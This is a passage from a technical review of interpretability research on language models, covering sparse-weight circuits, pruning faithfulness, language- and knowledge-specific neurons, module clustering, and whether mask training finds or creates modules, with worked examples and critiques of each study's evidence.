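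The full model does make this mistake, and so do dense models of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in a comment also causes the sparse model to close a flat list twice. These errors are better evidence for the mechanism than the circuit's low loss, because they occur in the unpruned model on prompts that the search never used.

However, the bracket circuit is more complicated than the diagram shows. The researchers removed some redundant parts by hand and rescaled others to compensate, and their description leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons. They interpreted circuits by hand for only three of the 20 tasks, choosing tasks that looked simple, and each circuit took about a day.

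### Size, capability and scale

At the same pretraining loss, circuits in the sparse model were on average about 16 times smaller across the tasks than those in the dense model. Ablating a circuit severely damaged performance on its task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

The factor of 16 refers to edges, which exaggerates the difference in neurons. Suppose a circuit has 20 neurons that read from 30 coordinates. In a dense model, each neuron reads from all 30, so the circuit has 600 edges. In a sparse model where each neuron reads from only five, it has 100. Part of the reduction therefore comes directly from setting weights to zero, and would appear even if both circuits had the same number of neurons.

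Making a model of fixed size sparser gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both. However, Gao and colleagues haven't managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Training for longer doesn't solve this, since it improves predictions but generally makes circuits larger.

Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. GPUs multiply solid blocks of numbers quickly, but scattered zeros prevent them from using most of that speed. Gao and colleagues expect some improvement but think sparse models are unlikely ever to approach the efficiency of dense ones. They hope instead to build interpretable models up to the level of GPT-3, or to study narrow but important behaviours such as deception.

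Even the small models can't be fully understood. On harder tasks, some concepts are still spread over several nodes that also do other things. Some nodes carry information in how strongly they are active, so describing when they are active isn't enough to explain what they do.

### Bridges to a dense model

Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", which translate between the two models' residual streams before every attention and MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder that maps the dense model's activations to the sparse model's, and a decoder that maps them back.

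Training rewards accurate translation in both directions. It also rewards hybrids, which start in one model and switch to the other partway through, for matching the dense model's predictions. Each hybrid switches only once, so training doesn't cover most possible mixtures of layers.

In the main test, the researchers gave both models a double-quoted string. They changed the sparse model's quote-type channel to the value it has for a single-quoted string, then used the bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. In a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, the effect was weaker but in the expected direction.

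These results show that the dense model has a direction in its residual stream that affects its choice of quote mark. They don't show that it computes the quote type with two neurons or retrieves it with one head. The bridges were trained to make this kind of translation work, and the paper notes that each bridge is a form of sparse autoencoder. An ordinary sparse autoencoder might have found the same direction.

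There is little other evidence that sparse and dense models share circuits. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to choose steps in simple logical proofs, using the same method to sparsify weights. Circuits from dense models and from models with 75% of their weights set to zero shared few connections, sometimes hardly more than a random baseline. The models could still share a mechanism if they carry out the same steps with different heads and neurons.

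### Pruning can find the wrong circuit

The main criticism comes from *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026), which repeated the work with models trained on simple English stories. Sparse models had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, with mixed results on the third. Drori measured circuit size in nodes, so this reduction isn't just a result of having fewer connections.

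Drori then gave the search a task that the model had never learned. In sentences that begin like "when Leo ran," the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search found a circuit with about 30 nodes that did this with a loss below 0.05. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", needed only about 10 nodes, but the result shows that the search can build a solution that the full model doesn't use.

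Some nodes also played different roles in the circuit than in the full model. In one circuit, a node was negative on female names, though it was positive on male names in the full model. In another, a head that normally attends to the name spread its attention evenly over the whole sentence. The circuit still worked because it kept only value channels that respond to names.

The clearest failure came from a task in which a pronoun has to match the gender of the first of two names. All the prompts used for pruning had one male and one female name, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. Drori ran the search 100 times, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the circuits from those 77 runs failed almost completely when both names had the same gender, although the full model gave the right answer an average probability of 81% on those prompts.

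Drori used zero ablation because it usually gave smaller circuits than mean ablation, but later suspected that mean ablation would have been more faithful. With mean ablation, the circuit for matching a pronoun to a name had around 100 nodes. The normalisation layers also helped keep the circuits small, because they amplify whatever signal remains after pruning. Holding the amplification at its normal level made the circuits much larger.

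These results weaken the comparison of circuit sizes, which depends entirely on pruning. They don't directly undermine the bracket circuit, which correctly predicted mistakes by the full model. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that mean ablation is an incomplete test. In early experiments, they tried a stricter one, replacing the values of removed nodes with values from random text, and found it much harder to find a circuit that still worked.

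### Evidence that doesn't depend on pruning

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided the problem by removing one weight at a time from the full model. A language model used the places where each removal changed the predictions most to write a simple rule for when the weight matters, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'". A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else undid at most 25%. The rule also had to hold on ten new samples of text.

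| Model | Weights set to zero | Other weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | About 99% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | About 98% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | None | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | None | 0.4% |

Drori's two models give the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training text. Part of the gap may arise because removing one weight from a dense model usually changes very little, so the language model has little to describe. Even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights had no reliable rule, although the rules could refer only to nearby tokens and so couldn't express more abstract roles.

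*Sparse Transformer* limits activations instead of weights. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, but only eight can be active at a time. Given a description of a neuron, a language model was 86.6% accurate at predicting whether new text would activate it, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was 60.5% for neurons in a dense model with the same loss and 66.7% for those in a dense model with the same number of neurons.

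The researchers then trained a smaller dense MLP to imitate the sparse one. Each neuron in the dense MLP combined about 150 neurons from the sparse one. This is direct evidence that readable neurons can become polysemantic when a model has to do the same computation with fewer neurons, at least in a five-layer model trained on children's stories.

### Making existing models sparse

Getting sparse circuits may not require training a new model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reports that further training can remove all but about 0.4% of the attention connections in models with up to 7 billion parameters without increasing their loss. Circuits for particular tasks then had up to 100 times fewer edges. But the method only makes attention sparse, so it does little about polysemantic MLP neurons.

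In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) rewrote every attention and MLP weight matrix in the pretrained GPT-2 small as the product of two sparse matrices. This creates new units between the two matrices, each with only a few inputs and outputs. They then fine-tuned the nonzero values. The resulting model predicted text about as well as a sparse model they had trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights, and it needed less than 1% as much training data.

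Circuits in the two models were of similar size on greater-than and gendered pronouns. On indirect object identification and a task about code documentation, removing the circuit from the model trained from scratch had almost no effect on its performance or even improved it. The rewritten GPT-2 had working circuits on all four tasks. Only about 68% of the weights in the model trained from scratch were zero, so this is not a strong test of Gao and colleagues' method. But the results suggest that some of the complexity of circuits in dense models comes from the units researchers use to describe them, and that using different units can reduce it without training a sparse model from scratch.

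## Subnetworks for whole skills, languages and kinds of knowledge

The circuits described so far each explain one narrow choice, such as a verb, a city or a quote mark. Researchers have also looked for the neurons behind broader abilities, such as writing code, using French or answering questions about biology, and for neurons tied to safety training. A broad ability has no single right and wrong answer whose logits can be compared, so most of these studies start by finding neurons that are more active on one kind of text than on others.

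The resulting sets often contain thousands of neurons, too many to describe one by one, so the evidence for them comes mostly from ablation. But many studies measure only the harm to the target ability and don't check whether other abilities are harmed as much.

### Comparing activity on two kinds of text

In early experiments, Pochinkov tried to separate coding from other abilities in Meta's OPT and Galactica models, which had up to 6.7 billion parameters. The method was to count how often each neuron's activation was above zero on code and on general text, remove the neurons with the highest ratio between the two counts, and repeat. Separability was 0% if accuracy on the two kinds of text fell together, and 100% if accuracy on one could fall to zero without affecting the other.

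Code and general text were about 65–75% separable in the best cases. Python was much harder to separate from other code, at under 10% in the smallest models and 25–35% in the larger ones. The general text contained some code, so code and general text could never have separated completely. Accuracy also sometimes rose again after further pruning, which suggests that the model had other ways to do the task.

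Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024), in *Modularity in Transformers*, applied a similar method to many kinds of text in Mistral 7B Instruct, an open model from the French company Mistral. They adapted the selection rule from *Dissecting Language Models* (Pochinkov and Schoots, 2024):

score = average |activation| on the target text / average |activation| on general text

A neuron that averages 0.9 on medical papers and 0.3 on general text scores 0.9/0.3 = 3. (The published formula inverts this ratio, presumably by mistake, since that would pick the neurons least tied to the target.) For each kind of text, the researchers removed the highest-scoring neurons until the model's accuracy at predicting the next token in that text fell by 20%. Even this fairly small loss required removing a lot of neurons, 3.4% on average (about 15,600 of 458,752), with a standard deviation of 2.6 percentage points.

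They then measured the harm to other kinds of text and to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects. Some of the damage was predictable. Removing the neurons for PubMed Central, a collection of medical papers, lowered scores in professional medicine, medical genetics, clinical knowledge, anatomy, and college biology and chemistry. Other results are harder to explain. Removing the neurons for legal opinons barely changed the score in professional law, and removing those for code raised the score in abstract algebra to 118% of its normal level. Removing the neurons for philosophy papers did more harm on the proceedings of the European Parliament than removing the neurons selected for those proceedings.

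Pochinkov and colleagues also repeated the selection in a copy of Mistral with random weights. Kinds of text that shared many neurons in the trained model tended to share many in the random one too, although there were large differences and overlaps were generally lower in the trained model. The researchers interpret this as a sign that a random network already contains some useful structure, which training refines. A simpler explanation is that similar texts contain similar words, which produce similar activations in any network. Either way, a sensible pattern of overlaps isn't enough to show that training gave the model separate parts for separate subjects.

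### Neurons for languages

A single ratio isn't enough for comparing many languages at once. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, proposed a score called language activation probability entropy (LAPE) and used it on two families of open models, LLaMA-2 and BLOOM. It has three steps:

1. For each neuron, measure the share of tokens in each language on which its activation is above zero.
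2. Divide these shares by their total, so that they add up to 1.
3. Compute the entropy of the result, −Σ p log p, which is low when one or two languages account for most of the total.

Suppose a neuron is active on 60% of French tokens, 3% of English ones and 3% of Chinese ones. Its shares are 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045, and its entropy is 0.37. A neuron active on 60% of tokens in all three languages has an entropy of 1.10, the highest possible for three languages.

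The second step discards how active the neuron is overall. A neuron that is active on 0.6%, 0.03% and 0.03% of tokens also scores 0.37, although it is rarely active in any language. Tang and colleagues therefore require a neuron to be active on more than a threshold share of tokens in at least one language. According to *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), they set this threshold at the 95th percentile of all the shares and then kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy. That would be about 3,500 neurons in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model.

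The threshold can be high. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) used LAPE to compare programming languages. A neuron had to be active on more than 53% of the tokens in at least one language in CodeLlama 7B, and more than 55% in Llama 3.1 8B.

Researchers choose the number of language neurons rather than discover it. A rule that keeps the lowest-scoring 1% of neurons will return 1% in any model. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) tried cutoffs from 1% to 5%.

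The label "language-specific" can also be misleading. A neuron that is equally active in two languages and inactive in the rest has low entropy, so it counts as specific to both. The score also depends on which languages the researchers compare, as *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025) points out. A neuron that responds to Spanish and Portuguese will look specific to Spanish if the comparison doesn't include Portuguese.

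That paper also tries a score that avoids the problem by ranking neurons within each language separately, according to how often their activation passes a high percentile. But without a comparison between languages, nothing stops the same neuron from ranking high in all of them. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) found many such neurons when it simply collected those that stayed active throughout a language's sentences. The sets were large and overlapped across languages. (In this paper, a neuron's activation is the output of the activation function. In a gated MLP, that is the gate branch alone, before it multiplies the up branch.)

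LAPE measures how active a neuron is, not how much it affects the model's output. A neuron may be active only on French because it helps the model write French, or because it responds to French words but has little effect on later layers. Telling these apart requires ablation, and some of the clearest figures for languages come from the work on factual knowledge described below.

### Dividing all the neurons into modules

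Unlike the methods above, which start from a list of abilities, clustering starts from the neurons and groups those that seem to belong together. Pochinkov and colleagues clustered Mistral's neurons with MoEfication, which groups the neurons in each layer by their incoming weights. Neurons with similar incoming weights respond to similar inputs, so they are often active together. The method split each layer into 128 clusters of 112 neurons.

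The researchers then checked whether the neurons they had selected for one kind of text fell into a few clusters or were spread over all of them. These neurons were more concentrated in the trained model than in the random one, especially in the early and late layers. In the middle layers, a neuron's cluster was less predictive of which kind of text it was important for. The groupings produced by the two methods therefore match only partly.

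Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, grouped neurons and prompts at the same time. They worked with Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Each module in their scheme is a group of neurons paired with a group of prompts on which those neurons are especially active. The algorithm starts from an ordinary clustering and tries to maximise

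score = average activation within modules × balance of module sizes

It moves each neuron in turn to the module that gives the highest score, then does the same with each prompt, and repeats both steps until nothing moves. The balance term stops it from putting nearly everything into one module. Activations are absolute values on a common scale, so a neuron whose activations are always large has no advantage.

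Yu, Li and colleagues set the number of modules at 5, 10, 15 or 20. With ten, each module in the 3-billion-parameter model has about 40,000 neurons on average. A language model then named the modules from the prompts that activated them most. One of the ten modules was named "Algorithmic Programming". With twenty, there were separate modules for analysing and debugging code and for software and system programming. The researchers see this as a hierarchy of functions in the model. However, any clustering method will produce smaller groups when set to produce more of them, and prompts about programming can be divided in the same way without looking at a model.

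Their most striking figure is a heatmap in which each group of neurons is active on its own prompts and quiet on the others. This pattern is to be expected, because the algorithm was built to maximise activity within modules. It also assigns every neuron to exactly one module, so modules can't overlap. The researchers describe this as a simplification that captures each neuron's main function.

In a more independent test, a simple classifier used the average activity of each module to predict what kind of prompt the model was reading, such as mathematics, translation or writing. With 15 modules in the largest model, it was right 82.4% of the time using the new method's modules, slightly more than the 79.1% it reached using modules from k-means. The comparison didn't include random groups of neurons, whose average activity would also carry some information about the topic. The main experiments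 don't ablate any module, so they don't show whether the model needs its "programming" neurons to program, or whether it needs them for anything else.

### Methods borrowed from brain imaging

AlKhamissi and colleagues (2024) looked for a "language network" in language models by comparing how strongly units responded to sentences and to strings of meaningless words, a contrast that neuroscientists use to find language areas in people. Ablating the most selective units badly damaged the models' performance on language tasks, while ablating random units did not. This shows that the selected units matter, but it is harder to show that they are specific to language, since almost any task given to a language model requires language.

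Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, borrowed independent component analysis (ICA). This technique assumes that a set of recorded signals is a mixture of a smaller number of independent sources. With several microphones in a room where several people are talking, for example, ICA can recover the separate voices. In symbols,

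X = AS

where X contains the recorded signals, S the sources and A the amount of each source in each signal. ICA estimates both A and S from X alone.

For a language model, the signals are the activations of its units as it processes a text. Units that draw heavily on the same source tend to rise and fall together. The researchers kept the units with the largest values for each source and called each set a functional network. These units, which they call "neurons", are the output dimensions of the MLP layers. GPT-2 has 9,216 of them (12 layers × 768 dimensions).

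They fine-tuned GPT-2 on eight tasks, then masked ten networks, which together contained less than 2% of the output dimensions. For comparison, they also masked a random 15% of the dimensions. Reading comprehension is scored by F1, which measures how closely the model's answer matches the correct one, and the other tasks are scored by accuracy.

| Task | Normal (%) | Random 15% masked (%) | Ten networks masked (%) |
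|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical acceptability (CoLA) | 77.8 | 73.8 | 57.7 |
| Paraphrases (MRPC) | 79.4 | 79.4 | 73.8 |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 87.6 | 87.2 | 81.0 |
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 91.6 | 90.8 | 54.4 |
| Whether one sentence implies another (MNLI) | 68.5 | 68.8 | 60.0 |
| Whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI) | 87.5 | 85.7 | 68.1 |
| News topics (AG News) | 86.1 | 84.9 | 55.6 |
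| Reading comprehension (SQuAD) | 34.0 | 31.5 | 13.4 |

The networks clearly contain important units, since masking them did far more harm than masking a random set more than seven times as large. On news topics, masking one network of just 36 output dimensions lowered accuracy from 86.1% to 57.5%, though masking another network of 72 lowered it only to 84.7%.

But units can be important without having a specific function. Performance fell on every task, and Liu and colleagues didn't test how masking a network that mattered for one task affected another. They would need that test to show, for example, that the networks whose masking lowered sentiment accuracy have something to do with sentiment.

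The results for two larger models look more like a general breakdown. With ten networks masked, Qwen2.5-3B scored exactly 0% on five of seven tasks, including sentiment. Guessing on the sentiment task would give about 50%, so a model that had lost only its ability to recognise sentiment would still have got some answers right. Qwen had stopped producing usable answers, and the researchers describe its text as no longer coherent or relevant to the task.

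One possible reason is the choice of unit. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah found that a few coordinates of the residual stream take extreme values in trained models. Output dimensions that write to those coordinates vary a lot, so they could easily have large values in A, and masking them could disrupt every later layer, whatever the task. A random 15% is a weak control because it doesn't match the networks in size or activity. A better control would mask an equal number of the most variable units outside the networks.

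The networks were also not very stable. Liu and colleagues extracted ten template networks from 100 texts of each kind (news, Wikipedia, mathematics and code), then looked for matches in networks from other texts. They counted a match when the IoU was above 0.2, a level that two sets of 30 units reach when they share only ten. In GPT-2, nine of the ten templates had matches in all four kinds of text, which again suggests general functions. In ChatGLM3-6B, a Chinese open model, the ten templates had only 19 matches in total. The researchers suggest that larger models divide their functions more finely, so that ten networks per text are too few to capture them. Alternatively, ICA may find a somewhat different set of networks each time.

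In Qwen, two templates did appear almost only with code. These would have been good candidates for a cross-task test.

The researchers also ran the opposite experiment, keeping only the networks. They conclude that about 10% of the units are enough for acceptable performance. GPT-2 reached its normal score with about 8% of the output dimensions for paraphrases and 23% for grammatical acceptability. Some of the successes in the larger models mean little. On grammatical acceptability, Qwen scored 69.13% with 64, 128, 256 or 512 networks, and with nothing masked. That is the share of acceptable sentences in the test set, so the model could have got the same score by calling every sentence acceptable.

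A follow-up, *Pruning Large Language Models by Identifying and Preserving Functional Networks* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2025), used ICA to decide which fifth of the MLP to remove from LLaMA-2 7B and Vicuna 7B. It first put each unit's activity on a common scale, which removes the advantage of highly variable units. The pruned Vicuna averaged 54.2% on six general tests, compared with 59.2% for the full model and 52.8% for a model pruned by an ordinary method that scores units one at a time. But the method ran ICA on 80 groups of texts, extracted 128 networks per layer each time, and kept every unit that appeared in any of those networks, which makes up to 10,240 networks in a layer with 11,008 neurons. With so many networks merged, the result doesn't test whether any of them has a function of its own.

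### A different mask for each kind of task

Work on reducing the computation models need offers another test of whether different tasks need different neurons. If they do, a mask chosen with data from a task should work better on that task than a mask chosen with general text. In *SEAP*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built five masks for LLaMA-2, one each for code, mathematics, common sense, understanding text, and factual questions. A small classifier picks a mask based on the prompt.

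The masks cover MLP units and whole attention heads. In the better of two versions, a unit's score is the variance of its activation on the task's data times the square of the size of its weights. The full LLaMA-2 7B model averaged 59.4% on nine multiple-choice tests, compared with 58.5% at 20% pruning and 47.0% at 50%.

The useful comparison is with a method that applies the same formula but uses a single mask based on general text. When both methods divided the pruning among the layers in the same way, the single mask averaged 54.5% at 20% pruning and 38.9% at 50%. Choosing the mask with task data therefore raised the average by about 4 points at 20% pruning and 8 points at 50%.

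Some of that gain may come from format. The task data consisted of questions and answers like those in the tests, while the general text did not, so the task masks may have kept neurons that help with answering questions of any kind. Comparing masks from different tasks would help test this. Liang and colleagues calibrated on one dataset and tested on others, and report that data from the same category usually did less harm and that a related dataset sometimes worked better than the target's own. They give no figures for these results, so it is hard to say how much of the gain depends on the kind of task.

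The masks are also too large to describe a skill. At 20% pruning, each mask keeps 80% of the units, so any two must share at least 60% of the units. The result is evidence that the neurons that can be removed differ between tasks.

### The dispute over knowledge neurons

The idea that single facts have their own neurons comes from *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* by Dai, Dong and colleagues (2022). They studied BERT, an older model that fills in blanks, with prompts such as "Paris is the capital of ___". They used integrated gradients, starting from an activation of zero, to score each neuron's effect on the probability of the right answer. They called the neurons that scored above a threshold the fact's "knowledge neurons". To test these neurons, they doubled their activations or set them to zero and looked at the effect on the answer.

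Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) replied in "What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?" that the same editing methods could change grammatical choices as well as facts. They called the thesis at best an oversimplification and argued that MLP weights store complex patterns that don't amount to knowledge. The dispute is partly about what a successful edit proves. If changing a few neurons makes "France" less likely after "Paris is the capital of", those neurons affect that prediction. To show that they store knowledge of the fact, the edit should also change the model's answers when the question is worded differently.

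Dai and colleagues' method had practical limits too. As Chen, Dejl and Toni (2025), in *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, note, it was designed for models like BERT and for answers that consist of a single token. Their own method, QRNCA, extends it to current models and longer answers, and tries to remove neurons that aren't specific to the question:

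1. Turn the question into a multiple-choice one, so that the model has to give only a letter. Use three different prompts and shuffle the options.
2. Score each neuron with integrated gradients, as before.
3. Multiply the score by log(N / (n + 1)), where N is the number of questions and n is the number for which the neuron scores highly.
4. Keep the top 20 neurons, then drop any that score highly for more than 30% of the questions.

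The third step gives less weight to neurons that score highly for many questions. With 552 questions, it multiplies a neuron's score by log(552/6) = 4.5 if the neuron scores highly for five of them, and by log(552/138) = 1.4 if it scores highly for 137. The last step removes, among others, some neurons in the last two layers that promote the letters "B" and "C", the names of months, or punctuation. Without that step, the neurons for a biology question would include some that merely help the model answer "C".

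Chen and colleagues applied this to Llama-2-7B, which has 352,256 neurons. One set of questions covered six school subjects, from biology to geography. The other asked for facts such as a person's birthplace or employer, in six languages. On average, QRNCA kept 12.9 neurons per question for the subjects and 15.2 for the languages. (It measures the up branch of the gated MLP, but scaling that branch scales the neuron's activation by the same factor, so the results apply to neurons in the usual sense.)

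### Reading specificity from a table

To test each question's neurons, Chen and colleagues doubled their activations or set them to zero. They measured the change in the probability of the right answer, both on that question and on random questions from other subjects or languages. The table gives the ratio of the two changes:

| How the neurons were chosen | Subjects, doubled | Subjects, set to zero | Languages, doubled | Languages, set to zero |
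|---|---|---|---|---|
| QRNCA | 4.4 | 5.6 | 41.2 | 36.0 |
| QRNCA with common neurons left in | 2.8 | 1.8 | 10.4 | 8.5 |
| QRNCA without step 3 | 2.5 | 1.1 | 6.5 | 2.2 |
| Dai and colleagues' method, adapted | 1.0 | 1.0 | 6.7 | 1.8 |
| Highest activation | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| At random | 1.0 | 0.55 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

A ratio of 1 means that the neurons affect other questions as much as the one they were selected for, so they aren't specific to it, however large the effect is. The 5.6 for QRNCA means that setting the neurons to zero changed the answer to the question they were selected for 5.6 times as much as the answers to unrelated ones. For example, the probability of the right answer might fall by 28% on that question and 5% on unrelated ones.

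Neurons with the highest activations have ratios near 1 in every column, so a neuron that is active on a question isn't necessarily specific to it. The adapted version of Dai and colleagues' method does no better on school subjects. This counts against the original claim, although Chen and colleagues tested the method on a different model and used multiple-choice questions instead of fill-in-the-blank prompts.

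A ratio doesn't show the sizes of the two effects. The 36.0 in the last column could come from changes of 36% and 1%, or of 3.6% and 0.1%. The ratio is also unreliable when both changes are tiny, which is probably why random neurons score 2.0 in one column.

Setting the neurons QRNCA selected to zero changed the model's choice on 18.2% of the subject questions and 24.8% of the language questions, compared with 0.3% for random neurons. These effects are moderate in absolute terms but impressive for thirteen neurons out of 352,256. The model gave the same answer without these neurons on about four questions in five, so it must have had other ways to reach those answers.

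The high ratios are also partly due to how the neurons were selected. Steps 3 and 4 favour neurons that score highly on few other questions, so the remaining neurons are bound to affect other questions less. Removing the common neurons was enough by itself to raise the ratio from 1.8 to 5.6 for subjects and from 8.5 to 36.0 for languages. This doesn't make the result wrong, because the method is meant to find neurons specific to a question, but the ratio describes only the selected neurons and not everything the model uses to answer.

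Chen and colleagues also measured the main effect on the same question they had used to choose the neurons, so the test covers single questions rather than whole subjects. A set of biology neurons should also affect answers to other biology questions, and the table doesn't show whether these neurons do.

### Subjects and languages compared

Chen and colleagues also combined the neurons for all the questions in each subject or language and measured how much these sets overlapped. The overlap was between 35% and 49% for any two subjects and between 2% and 13% for any two languages. Biology and geography overlapped most, slightly more than biology and chemistry. With this much overlap between subjects, it is hard to speak of separate sets of neurons for chemistry and physics.

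Languages look much more separate, which fits their higher ratios in the table. But the overlaps don't closely follow how the languages are related, since French shared more with Russian (13%) than with English (8%). Low overlap also needn't mean separate modules, because the method of selecting neurons can produce it. Questions in different languages also contain different words, so some of these neurons may deal with the words rather than the facts.

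The researchers plotted the neurons on a map of the model and reported visible regions for the subjects in the middle layers. Only the vertical position on this map, which shows the layer, is meaningful. The order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary, because shuffling them together with their weights would not change the model's outputs. Two neurons side by side on the map are therefore no more closely connected than two at opposite ends of the layer.

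Chen and colleagues also used the activity of each subject's neurons alone to predict the right answers to new questions. The predictions were right 96% of the time in biology and 89% in geography, the same as the full model's answers. In chemistry they were right 67% of the time, compared with 71% for the model. The researchers suggest that such neurons could help detect hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. *H-Neurons* (December 2025) is about neurons associated specifically with hallucination. A neuron is useful for detection if its activity correlates with whether answers are true or false, even if it doesn't help produce them. For instance, it may respond to a result that earlier layers have already computed.

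## Whether masking finds modules or creates them

The neurons that Chen and colleagues selected for any two languages overlapped by at most 13%. The sparsity penalty used in mask training can produce low overlap by itself, so this figure suggests, but does not establish, that the model has separate parts for separate languages. The search, the ablation and the measure of modularity can also give misleading results. Much of the evidence on these problems comes from small networks for arithmetic or image recognition, because researchers can retrain them many times and build a known structure into them.

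### Sparsity and overlap

Suppose a model uses the same 100 neurons for two tasks, and the neurons are interchangeable, so that any ten of them are enough for either task. With a sparsity penalty, the search keeps only ten neurons for each task and picks them at random. On average, the two masks contain 19 distinct neurons between them and share one, an IoU of about 5%. A third of the time they share none. A researcher would see two almost separate modules, although the model uses the same neurons for both tasks.

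If two masks each keep a share p of the neurons, chosen at random, their intersection over union (IoU) is about p / (2 − p). That gives 5% when the masks keep a tenth of the neurons, 33% when they keep half and 82% when they keep nine tenths. An overlap therefore means little unless it is compared with this chance level.

Yu and colleagues found that their masks for two kinds of agreement, the number and the gender of words such as "themselves" and "herself", shared 18% of their edges but only 0.9% of their weights. They suggested that the two tasks follow a similar procedure but need different stored information. However, the agreement masks kept about 3% of the weights on average, and two random masks of that size would share about 1.6%. The overlap in weights is therefore no higher than chance, as it would also be if many of the weights were interchangeable. The edge masks were about as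 sparse, so their 18% overlap is far above chance.

A simple check is to extract two masks for the same task. In the invented example, they would also have an IoU of only about 5%. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, ran this check on masks over single weights. They trained ten small networks to sort photographs into ten classes, chose ten pairs of classes for each network, and trained two masks for every pair. The two masks had an average IoU of 93%, so random choices among interchangeable weights can't explain much of what these masks showed.

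The result may not carry over to other models. Csordás and colleagues trained these networks without dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. They expect dropout to encourage redundant parts, in which case different masks could select different parts. A language model can also have several circuits for the same task, with little overlap between them.

Ablating the selected neurons also exposes the problem. In the example, removing the ten neurons in the first mask leaves 90 others, and both tasks still work. A loss that rewards completeness, like DiscoGP's, would prevent the mistake, because a mask would have to keep at least 91 of the 100 neurons to make the rest fail, and any two such masks would share at least 82.

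The strength of the penalty also needs care. A penalty that is too weak leaves unneeded weights in both masks, so the tasks seem to share more than they do, while one that is too strong removes weights that the task requires. Csordás and colleagues choose the strength by training a mask on everything the network can do, raising the penalty until performance starts to fall, then lowering it until the mask keeps, for example, more than 95% of the original performance. They also found that the share of weights that the masks had in common changed with the size of the network, even among networks that could all do the task. For these reasons, they avoid drawing conclusions from overlap alone and prefer to measure what happens when they remove a mask's weights.

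### The search as a form of learning

Training a mask can give a network new behavior without changing its weights. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten neurons out of 100, and each is a possible mask. If the correct answer to each of 40 two-choice prompts were set at random, and each mask answered by coin flip, about 16 masks would get all 40 right by luck. Masks on a real network don't behave like independent coins, but the example shows how much freedom the search has. Testing on new prompts would reveal a lucky mask, which would get only about half of them right.

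A mask can also create a solution that does work on new data. Csordás and colleagues discuss a 2019 study by Zhou and colleagues, who trained masks on networks with frozen random weights and got well above chance on image tasks. In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020) found a subnetwork of a large random network that matched a smaller network with trained weights at classifying ImageNet photographs. The random network's weights were never trained, so all the learning happened in the choice of mask.

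Csordás and colleagues give several reasons to expect that masking is less likely to create modules in trained networks. Training has already produced subnetworks suited to the task, and the mask is learned only from data the network was trained on, so selecting an existing solution should be the easiest way to do well. They also note that Zhou and colleagues' masks did worse on harder tasks. The ImageNet result weakens this last reason, because ImageNet is much harder than the small datasets Zhou and colleagues used.

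Csordás and colleagues also tested directly whether training a mask creates a new way of doing the task. They applied a trained mask to about half the network, either the early layers or the late ones, and left the other half intact. If the mask had created a new method, the masked half would probably not have worked with the normal signals in the other half. In nearly every case, performance fell only a little. The exception was a very large network for addition, which did much worse when the mask covered only its early layers. A smaller version of the same network behaved like the rest. Csordás and colleagues suspect that the large network combined several routes to the answer and that the mask removed only part of some of them.

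This is good evidence that the masked layers still passed on information in roughly the usual form. It is weaker evidence that individual units kept their roles, because those roles could have changed within the masked half without affecting the other half.

*Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (Cao, Sanh and Rush, 2021) used random networks as a control for masks on language models. Researchers train probes, which are small classifiers, on a model's activations to find out whether they contain some piece of linguistic information, such as a word's part of speech. An accurate probe may have learned the task itself, in which case its accuracy is weak evidence about the model. Cao and colleagues therefore compared a mask trained on the model's weights with an ordinary probe, a small MLP. The mask was more accurate than the MLP on pretrained models and less accurate on random ones,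 so mask training relied more than the MLP did on what the model already contained. The masks may still have learned something from random weights.

But a trained language model contains many more useful features than a random network, and a mask can combine them in new ways. A method that fails on a random network might still create something new in a trained one. Drori's search, for example, found a circuit of about 30 nodes for a task the model had never learned. Testing a method on a trained model with an invented task is therefore a stricter control than testing it on a random network.

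### The choice of ablation

Yu and colleagues consider zero ablation the strictest test of a circuit, because other replacement values may still carry information that helps the circuit. They reject the usual objection that zeros put the model into states that never occur in normal use. When Wang and colleagues reported noisy results with zeros, Yu and colleagues attributed the noise to the circuit rather than the ablation.

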